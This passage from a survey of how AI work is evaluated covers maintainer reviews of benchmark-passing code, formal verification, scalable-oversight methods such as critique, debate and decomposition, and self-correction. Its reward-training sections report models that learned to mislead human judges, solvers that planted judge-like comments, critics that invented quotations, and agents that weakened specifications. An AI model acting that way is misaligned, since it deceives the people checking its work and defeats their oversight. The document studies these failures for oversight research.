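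The evaluators record several kinds of finding. A risk is a decision that may cause trouble, such as storing amounts without a currency. A sensitivity point is a decision that strongly affects one quality. A tradeoff point affects several qualities at once, often in opposite directions. The payments module is a tradeoff point because it makes new providers easy to add, but its failure stops every payment. A larger group then proposes and votes on scenarios of its own. If the group's priorities differ sharply from those in the first list, the architects may have been designing for the wrong goals.

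In ATAM, the people with a stake in the system decide which qualities matter, and experts predict whether the design will deliver them. A single grade would mix these two judgments. ATAM shares a weakness with rubrics, which is that experts analyze only the scenarios someone proposed. It also produces a list of risks instead of a score, so a developer can't easily use it to rank or train models.

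### What maintainers think of code that passes

Most benchmarks for AI programmers just run tests. For a long time the standard one was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model writes a change to the code, and a program runs tests to see whether the change fixes the problem without breaking anything.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked whether the people who run such projects would accept the changes that pass. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they didn't know which changes came from a model.

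The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so their verdicts are a noisy standard. After METR divided the AI acceptance rates by this figure to compensate, the rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, and roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points, and the published numbers imply that maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI changes that had passed.

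Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some changes had poor code quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code, and some did not properly fix the original problem despite passing the tests. Claude 4 Opus failed the tests much less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected most of the additional passing changes for quality alone. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality.

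METR doesn't conclude that models are incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, and better prompting might have fixed many of the faults. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old. However, the maintainers were told to overlook missing tests, which favored the models.

The study's main limitation for judging architecture is that the changes were small. The human fixes averaged about 17 lines, in projects whose design was settled long ago. An earlier comparison by METR used changes averaging over 500 lines, and none of the AI changes that passed the tests was ready to merge as written. But that comparison covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the changes.

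### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

Tests can also reject good work. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI withdrew its support for a benchmark it had released in August 2024. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the remaining problems were limiting progress.

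OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If those tests rejected every correct solution a model wrote, even a flawless model would score no more than 84%, so one that scored 80.9% would have almost no room to improve its score.

The second fault was that models had seen some of the problems and their solutions in training. The two faults make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original solution can pass a test that rejects every other correct solution, so past a certain point a higher score may be better evidence of memory than of skill.

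METR's maintainers found a wrongly rejected change in only one of the 27 problems they checked. The two results are compatible, because with so small a sample the true rate could be nearly 20%, and because a change can be functionally correct and still not be good enough to merge.

OpenAI later concluded that such faults arise because programmers write tests to check the particular change they are making, not to define what any correct solution must do. In February the company had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but after a later audit OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

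### FrontierCode

Another approach is to have maintainers write down what they would accept. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built this way. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria, which cover whether the change works, breaks anything or goes beyond its scope, and whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions.

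Programs check whatever can be checked automatically. For instance, they run the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where the tests should fail. A model judges qualities such as readability. Each criterion is either a blocker, meaning the maintainer would refuse to merge a change without it, or a weighted sign of quality. A change that misses any blocker scores zero. Any other change scores the weighted share of criteria it meets. This avoids the weakness of HealthBench's scoring, where several easy points can make up for a fatal omission.

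A criterion can capture a small piece of architecture. In one task, the model had to write a function that prints warnings and use it everywhere in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest straight to the error output. The result on the screen was identical to that of the maintainer's version, but if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go there. The maintainer had made bypassing the function a blocker.

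Each author looks for gaps in the criteria by trying to pass with a bad solution, as a lazy programmer might, then writes a valid but unusual solution to check that the criteria don't reject it. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives than with SWE-bench Pro.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in neighboring code that the request didn't mention. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, partly because reviewers kept finding subtle faults in the merged code.

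| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Points lost since version 1.1 | Score on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 21.2 | 47.5% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 23.9% | 26.1 | 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 26.5 | 44.2% |

In November, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported a score of 49.1% for the model on the new version. These scores are averages, and because missed blockers score zero, it is hard to work out from them what share of changes a maintainer would merge.

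Cognition has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells a coding agent and competes with most of the companies whose models it ranks. Its own model did fall from third place to sixth among the eight listed in the new version, but outsiders can't easily check the grading because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent models from training on them. In *FrontierCode 1.1*, the research group Epoch AI rates the new version "Not enough info".

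Even with perfect grading, FrontierCode would measure whether a model can work within an architecture that experienced people have already chosen. It provides much weaker evidence of whether the model could choose a good one.

### Making models extend their own code

A test of that ability has to show the consequences of a design. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) does this by giving a model a small programming task and then a series of new requirements, which it must meet by extending its own earlier code. The tests check only what the program does, so the model can organize the code as it likes. None of the 11 models tested got through every round of even one of the 20 problems. In about 80% of runs, complexity became more concentrated in a few tangled functions as the rounds went on. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones probably get further.

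The method is the software version of checking medical advice against patient outcomes, with two advantages. Researchers can compress years of changes into hours, and they can put two designs through the same changes, which a company can't do with a design it rejected.

The benchmark replaces an architect's prediction of how hard a given change will be, but not the judgment of which changes are likely, which is made by whoever writes the later rounds. If the payment system's next requirement is a German launch, the second design is better, but if the next ten requirements concern only the look of the checkout page, the extra three days were wasted. A failure in a late round may mean that the earlier design was poor, or just that the new requirement was difficult. Telling these apart requires giving the same requirement to the same model on a well-designed version of the code. Small programs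 without real customers also leave out some of the most expensive changes, such as moving live data.

How long a change takes also depends on who makes it. If AI agents cut the 15 days of edits in the first payment design to four, and the other figures stay the same, the second design saves only two days, less than the three spent on it. An architect's experience of what is slow to change could therefore go out of date quickly, which is a reason to measure these times where possible.

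### What a formal specification can settle

Formal verification replaces tests with proof. Someone writes a specification, a formal statement of what a program must do, and a proof checker confirms that the program meets it for every allowed input. Formal verification used to be rare because it took experts years, even for a program as small as seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

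The project began with fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that software automatically converted these tests into specifications. Claude then proved that no input up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. The proofs total about 180 million lines for Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The guarantees cover 239 test entry points, not every way of using the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

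Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that a proof checker can't establish whether the formal model of a program matches the real code. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, but the point is sound. When researchers asked Claude to model Etcd, a widely used database, it essentially returned the textbook version of its underlying algorithm. The model passed every check but had little to do with the actual program. The Anthropic project largely avoids this problem because its proofs concern the compiled code itself, although they still rely on a model of the processor and of Linux.

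The other question is whether the specification matches what people want. Nearly everyone wants nearly every program never to crash, so "it never crashes" could serve as the specification for all 123 libraries without anyone asking what they were for. But it is a weak specification, because a program that ignored its input and stopped immediately would satisfy it. The compression software zlib has a published standard that provides a stronger one, and OpenNET reports that Claude was used to prove that the Linux kernel's version conforms to it. Most business software has no such document, and some of its rules exist only in people's heads. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that bugs breaking these implicit rules rarely trigger automatic detection.

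A model can draft the missing specification, but someone has to review it. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which model-written specifications accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones, and model judges missed a quarter of the failures. They also warn that rewarding an agent for finishing proofs can encourage it to weaken the specification instead of fixing the bug.

With a good specification, Claude could presumably prove that both payment designs never crash and always charge the right amount. A stricter specification could allow only the payments module to contact the card company, and even a simple program could enforce that rule. The first design would then fail, but only because someone had already decided that the second was better.

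## Tools that help an expert judge work beyond unaided reach

An AI system may be able to help an expert judge work even when no test, proof or later event can show whether the work is good. In assisted evaluation, a model points out possible flaws, splits the task into smaller pieces or argues the case for and against, and a person decides the final grade. Researchers usually call the wider field scalable oversight.

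The engineer's legal memo in the section on law, for example, omitted a statute passed last year. Finding that gap could take a lawyer a day of research. If a model names the statute, the lawyer can read it and decide within minutes whether it changes the advice.

### Sandwiching

To test whether these tools work, researchers need judges who can't evaluate the work unaided and someone who can check their verdicts afterward. Sandwiching, an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, uses a model that is better at a task than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts, who couldn't do the task alone, use the model and an oversight tool to do or judge it. The experts supply only the reference verdict. If the tool brings the non-experts close to that verdict, it might also help experts judge work that is beyond them.

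Bowman and colleagues ran the first such experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants discussed hard questions with a model and did better than unaided people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who went beyond one turn of conversation were less likely to be right. Participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and copied the model's when they didn't. That strategy can beat both the person and the model working alone without anyone catching an error, but it stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

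In one experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

Sandwiching fails when no expert is better than the model. Suppose the experts are right about 90 of 100 answers. One tool lets its users judge all 100 correctly, while another leads its users to the same judgments as the experts, including the ten mistakes. Measured against the experts, the first tool's users would score 90 and the second's would score 100, so the experiment would rank the worse tool higher.

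Researchers can get around this by using tasks with known answers, or by handicapping the judge, for example by hiding a text that the models can read. But then they have to assume that the results carry over to real work. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that hiding information is a poor imitation of a gap in ability, because a judge who has all the facts may still be unable to follow a sophisticated false argument.

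### Critique

In critique, a model lists possible flaws in the work, ideally attaching each one to a particular passage. A person then checks the list, discards the false alarms and grades the work. This saves effort only if a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. The missing statute meets that condition, but a warning that a payment system will be hard to change may not, because confirming it can take as much judgment as thinking of it.

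The person can also make mistakes while checking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a check by how often it passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. If these rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time and three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time. But if failing any one of the three checks is enough to reject a claim, the person's mistakes could also cause up to 27% of true claims to be rejected.

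OpenAI's CriticGPT is the best-known early critic. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and the team used reinforcement learning to train a GPT-4-type model to write critiques that would earn high ratings. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could much more easily tell a good critique from one that only sounded good.

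The trained critic caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Reviewers who started from the critic's comments wrote more thorough reviews than those working alone. They caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

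McAleese and colleagues also tried the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When contractors rechecked answers in which the critic had reported a problem, they lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In the other 76%, the reported problem was presumably wrong or too minor to matter much. A second contractor without a critique gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. The main tests also used short code, whereas a flaw in a system's architecture may be spread over many files, with no single line for the critic to quote.

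Evidence from experts is more limited. The graders for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of graded AI-written proofs, received a model's summary of possible issues and said it made them faster and better at detecting errors. The researchers found no significant difference in agreement, so the evidence of better accuracy is the graders' own impression.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Some were impressed that a model had read a paper's code and found a serious error. But in some comments, scientists said they had checked a criticism with Claude Code, another AI tool, and in others they said they had not read all the code. A flaw that takes hours to confirm may therefore get no independent human check.

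How much a model helps a person also depends on what it shows them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with paid online raters, who weren't professional fact-checkers. A model checked 1,918 sentences and was right 87.7% of the time. Raters then checked the 280 sentences on which the model was least confident. Their accuracy was 69.3% without help and 73.3% when they saw the model's search results and quotations from sources. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict produced no significant gain, because raters tended to follow the verdict even when it was wrong.

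Overall accuracy rose from 89.3% with unaided raters to 91.3% with raters who had evidence. Both figures combine the raters' majority vote on these 280 sentences with the model's verdicts on the others. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since people from earlier rounds could take part again and overall accuracy was 90.3% with a later group of unaided raters.

### Decomposition

Decomposition breaks a judgment that is too large for a person into several smaller ones. A person or a model splits the task, someone checks each part, and a rule combines the results. This works only if the parts cover everything that matters and the rule is right.

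An early example is *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), in which OpenAI researchers trained a model to summarize books averaging more than 100,000 words. The model summarized short passages, then summarized those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. A person could judge each summary against the short text it came from, and trace a doubtful statement back to the original passage. But this method can miss details that matter only in combination. If a detail in chapter 2 seems trivial until chapter 30, a person judging only the chapter 2 summary has no reason to object if the model leaves it out.

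Legal requirements are easier to separate. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles on debt cases in which the defendant never responds. The plaintiffs are debt buyers, companies that purchase unpaid debts and try to collect them. Staff attorneys spend about four minutes checking whether a debt buyer's papers satisfy more than a dozen requirements. In an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment, 4% had defects that should have prevented it.

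The researchers built an assistant that handles each requirement separately. It retrieves the relevant pages, and GPT-4.1 copies out the passages that bear on the requirement. A program confirms that these passages are in the file. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cites the passages, so the reviewer can check the recommendation without searching the whole file (55 pages on average).

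In a randomized test, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and reviewed real case files with or without the assistant. The reference verdict was the majority view of three trained annotators. The first row averages the published accuracies for all seven requirements in the test.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all seven | 88% | 93% | 94% |
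| Date of last payment is proven and recent enough | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed is proven | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Request doesn't exceed the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students with the assistant also took 26% less time per requirement. They caught the problem in 17 of the 18 reviews where the debt buyer had asked for too much, compared with 11 for students working alone. They caught the defect in nine of the 11 reviews where one should have blocked the judgment, compared with eight for students working alone.

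This is one of the better tests of assisted evaluation because it uses real files and people trained for the task. But the assistant alone was almost as accurate as the students who used it, and the one-point difference could be chance. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the tool helps people, but much weaker evidence that people using the tool are more accurate than the tool alone. The participants were also students rather than court attorneys, and they had up to ten minutes per case.

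Decomposition is riskier when the model doing it may be trying to mislead. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a model splits a false claim into many parts, only one of which is wrong, and no one can feasibly work out which. If there are 100 parts, checking one at random exposes the error only 1% of the time. The paper proposes having a second model estimate the probability that each part is correct, without having to solve it. It proves that this can work under certain assumptions, but the proof is about idealized models, and real ones may behave differently.

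### Debate

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers. They take turns trying to expose errors in each other's case, and a human or a weaker model decides who is right. Suppose one model says the engineer's employment ban is unenforceable and misstates a ruling to support that claim. The other model can quote the actual passage, and the judge can settle the point by checking only that quotation. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute, and on the judge recognizing a successful refutation.

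Early results on debate were mixed. Short debates in 2022 did not make judges more accurate on questions about a long text, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, Michael and colleagues let debaters quote from a text that the judge could not see, and debate worked better than "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models also helped weaker judges in this setting, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more.

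Debate is well suited to tasks where the text is hidden from the judge, because the debaters can quote the relevant passages. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also covered tasks without hidden information, such as mathematics and coding, where debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question directly.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested whether debate can correct people's existing beliefs. Among people with mainstream views about COVID-19, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after reading a debate, but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with a single adviser.

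Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people and chose ten scientific and technological topics that few of them would know. About half began with a false general belief about their topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but with a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement looks larger than it is because the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with 53 correct answers out of 92, and 92 people guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Another group, who read debates before discussing them, improved from 52% to 63%, so the benefit is probably real but modest. The discussion afterward did not improve accuracy further. Voting did better, and groups reached 65% when the votes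 of more confident members counted more.

Debate's effect on AI judges depended on the model. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. None of the three small open-weight models improved significantly.

Human judges can also respond to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026) studied 369 people judging debates about detective stories. They found that changing how one side presented its case moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. Both this study and the one by Carro and colleagues recruited members of the public online, so they provide little evidence of how much debate would help a specialist.

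### When approval becomes the reward

The effect of style is a more serious problem in training. If a model earns a reward whenever a person approves its answer, it can raise its reward by becoming more accurate or more convincing.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this on two tasks with known answers: answering questions about a long text and writing short programs. They trained small models with ordinary reinforcement learning, using rewards that imitated human judgments, and never asked the models to deceive anyone. People then judged work from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

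Training the model raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often its answers were correct. In one version of the question task, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterward. The trained model selected or invented supporting evidence. On the programming task, the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18 points. The programs had become harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test that the human judges wrote.

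The judges had little time and no AI help, and the models were far weaker than today's. Experts with more time would catch more errors. But the danger seen in the experiment applies to every tool in this section, because a model could also learn to write misleading critiques, decompositions or debate speeches if judges approve of them.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether adding an opponent reduces the problem. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the basic setup, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate setup, a critic first argued that the solution was wrong. The solver's reward was its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic received the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

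Without the critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all of its solutions contained tricks such as comments written to look like the judge's own. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. The two-point gain matters less than avoiding the later collapse in accuracy, because a developer can't tell when to stop training if nobody knows the right answers.

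The critics also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials they won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers limited them to 150 words. This limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. With a weaker judge, the critics often bluffed, for instance by inventing quotations. Kenton and colleagues think the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks without checkable answers, where a judge has less to check a persuasive argument against.

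### How the benefit changes with the gap

A helper that knows no more than the judge has little to offer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied five pairs of models on coding and logic problems. A critic could agree or disagree with a proposed answer before the weaker model judged it. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two.

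In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objection without testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but it is easy to measure whether a critic is better than the judge before using it. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique may provide most of the benefit of a debate with less work.

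Extra rounds may help when the judge is weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. Letting the solver answer the critic then raised the weakened judge's accuracy almost to what the normal judge achieved without a rebuttal. The extra round did not help the normal judge.

Rebuttals can't make up for every gap in strength between an overseer and the system it checks. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a contest between unequal players, with strength measured in Elo points, the chess scale on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. At a 400-point gap, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, but only 13.5% in Mafia, a game of hidden identities, and 10.0% in a search for backdoors in code. These rates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which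 each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, and they fall further when the system being overseen is stronger. They come from games between models, so the order of the tasks is more informative than the exact percentages.

The gap can also shrink because people improve. The unaided accuracy of the fact-checkers studied by Jain and colleagues rose from 75.1% to 82.7% with more practice. After that, seeing the model's evidence no longer helped them, and seeing its verdict and confidence too made them less accurate. A tool that helps a novice reviewer may therefore be useless or harmful to an expert, so a hospital or law firm would need to test it on its own staff and retest it as the staff and the model change.

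### Training models to write checkable answers

Another approach is to train a model to produce work that is easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with three roles. A "helpful" model wrote correct solutions to mathematics problems, a "sneaky" one wrote wrong solutions meant to look correct, and a small verifier learned to tell them apart. Training then rewarded the helpful model for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the sneaky one for wrong solutions that fooled it. The researchers repeated this cycle several times.

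As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful model's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky model's, although the training had used only the small verifier. The method can therefore produce clearer explanations or more convincing errors, depending on what the trainer rewards. To reward the explanations and not the errors, the trainer must know which solutions are correct, which is easy for problems with an answer key but not for treatment plans.

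Training for clarity can also make the solver less accurate, an effect known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. Accuracy did not fall, and the solutions appeared to become clearer, but the researchers have not yet measured whether people check them more accurately. The translator must also stay faithful to the original, because if it silently repaired a faulty step, a reviewer would approve reasoning that the solver never used.

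## Self-correction

With the tools in the previous section, a person still decides the final grade. Under Al-Dahle's argument, the only alternative to human evaluators is a reliable way for AI systems to improve themselves. The simplest version is to ask a model to check and correct its own answer.

People use "self-correction" to describe a model revising its answer either with or without new information from outside. A model gets outside information when it runs its code and sees a test fail, looks up a citation and finds no such case, or has a proof rejected by Lean. In self-correction proper, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction, the model has only its own answer and a request to review it. Outside information helps when it is reliable, but someone still has to supply the test, the database or the formal statement. Only intrinsic self-correction could replace an expert on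 a task that has no such check.

### When a second look helps

A second look can repair wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones. Let p be the model's accuracy at first, c the share of its wrong answers that it repairs, and e the share of its right answers that it spoils. Then

new accuracy = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)c

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then repairs 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. It repairs 6 answers and spoils 8, so its accuracy falls to 78%. The model is three times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but its accuracy still falls because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

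Accuracy rises only if c/e is greater than p/(1 − p), the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, notes how steeply this requirement rises with accuracy. The table keeps c at 30% and e at 10%:

| Accuracy at first | Repaired, per 100 questions | Spoiled, per 100 questions | New accuracy | c/e needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 5 | 60% | 1 |
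| 75% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 75% | 3 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 78% | 4 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 9.5 | 87% | 19 |

At 95% accuracy, a model that spoils more than about 5% of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it repairs every mistake.

More accurate models may also make mistakes that are harder to repair. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate model, at 94%, repaired 16.7% of its errors, while two weaker ones repaired 27% and 29%. For the most accurate model, self-correction raises accuracy only if it changes fewer than about 1.1% of the right answers to wrong ones.

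More rounds don't necessarily help. If c and e stay the same, accuracy moves toward c/(c + e), which is 75% in this example, wherever it started. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues derive a formula of this form, in which the distance to a fixed level shrinks by the same factor each round. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng turn the break-even condition into a stopping rule, under which the model revises again only while c/e exceeds p/(1 − p).

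### The generation–verification gap

Hopes for self-correction rest on the idea that recognizing a good answer is easier than producing one. The generation–verification gap is how much better a model is at recognizing good answers than at producing them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured it by having a model write 128 answers to each question, score them and keep the ones it rated highly. The gap was calculated as the accuracy of the answers the model kept minus the accuracy of all its answers. The table shows the results for three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2 on trivia questions and small Sudoku puzzles.

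| Parameters | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The gap for trivia was close to zero at every model size, presumably because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't recognize it either. Sudoku solutions are easy to check in principle, but only the largest model could take advantage of this. On school mathematics, the smallest models had no gap, and the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew with the computing power used in training. A stronger checker widened the gap, and a stronger writer narrowed it because its errors are harder to detect. When Song and colleagues trained models on answers the models had selected themselves, the gap nearly vanished within two or three rounds.

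These models are old, and later work has revisited the result for facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports a robust gap for invented facts, but only within a certain range of exposure to them in training.

Models can also fail to fix an error after it has been found. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) describes four tests with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by one to two points when the models reviewed their own answers, and rose by three to six when the researchers told them which answers were wrong. Even with this help, the models corrected only about 17% of their wrong answers in two of the tests. Picking one of the other options at random would have corrected 33%.

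### From failed prompts to training

Early papers on self-correction reported large gains, but Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the gains disappeared under fairer conditions. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

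Some of the earlier experiments used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising, which prevents it from changing right answers to wrong ones. With that help, GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5% on the same mathematics problems. Another experiment, on a constrained writing task, started from a poor prompt, and self-correction raised the score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements clearly, they got 81.8% on the first attempt, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

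In its first round of self-correction on the mathematics problems, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Reitich calculated that, because only nine answers were wrong to begin with, it must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. To break even, it would have had to correct wrong answers at about 21 times the rate at which it changed right ones to wrong.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the wider literature, similarly found no reliable evidence that prompting alone had produced successful self-correction, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback or large-scale training.

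In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's ability to correct its own answers. Before this training, the model scored 52.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems at the first attempt and 41.4% at the second. Ordinary training tended to produce a model that gave its best answer first and then barely changed it. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the second attempt first, while keeping the first attempt close to the original model's, and then trained both with a bonus for improvement between them.

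After training, the model's second attempt was 4.4 points better than its first, whereas before training it had been 11.2 points worse. The share of all problems on which the model changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share on which it corrected a wrong answer rose from 4.6% to 5.8%. So the model mainly learned to leave right answers alone. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that some newer training methods made models correct themselves often without making them more accurate.

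The trained model needed no outside help when answering, but its reward during training came from comparing its answers with known solutions, which don't exist for treatment plans.

### Reasoning models on checkable tasks

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering and often reconsider along the way. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most of this reconsidering only confirmed the first answer, and that usually less than 2% of it corrected a wrong one.

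Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, explicitly asked five models to revise their answers. The table shows some of their results, expressing repaired and spoiled answers as shares of all questions.

| Task | Model | Before | After | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
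| The same puzzles | Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Hard multiple-choice reasoning | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| The same questions | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 85.1% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Expert-level multiple-choice questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

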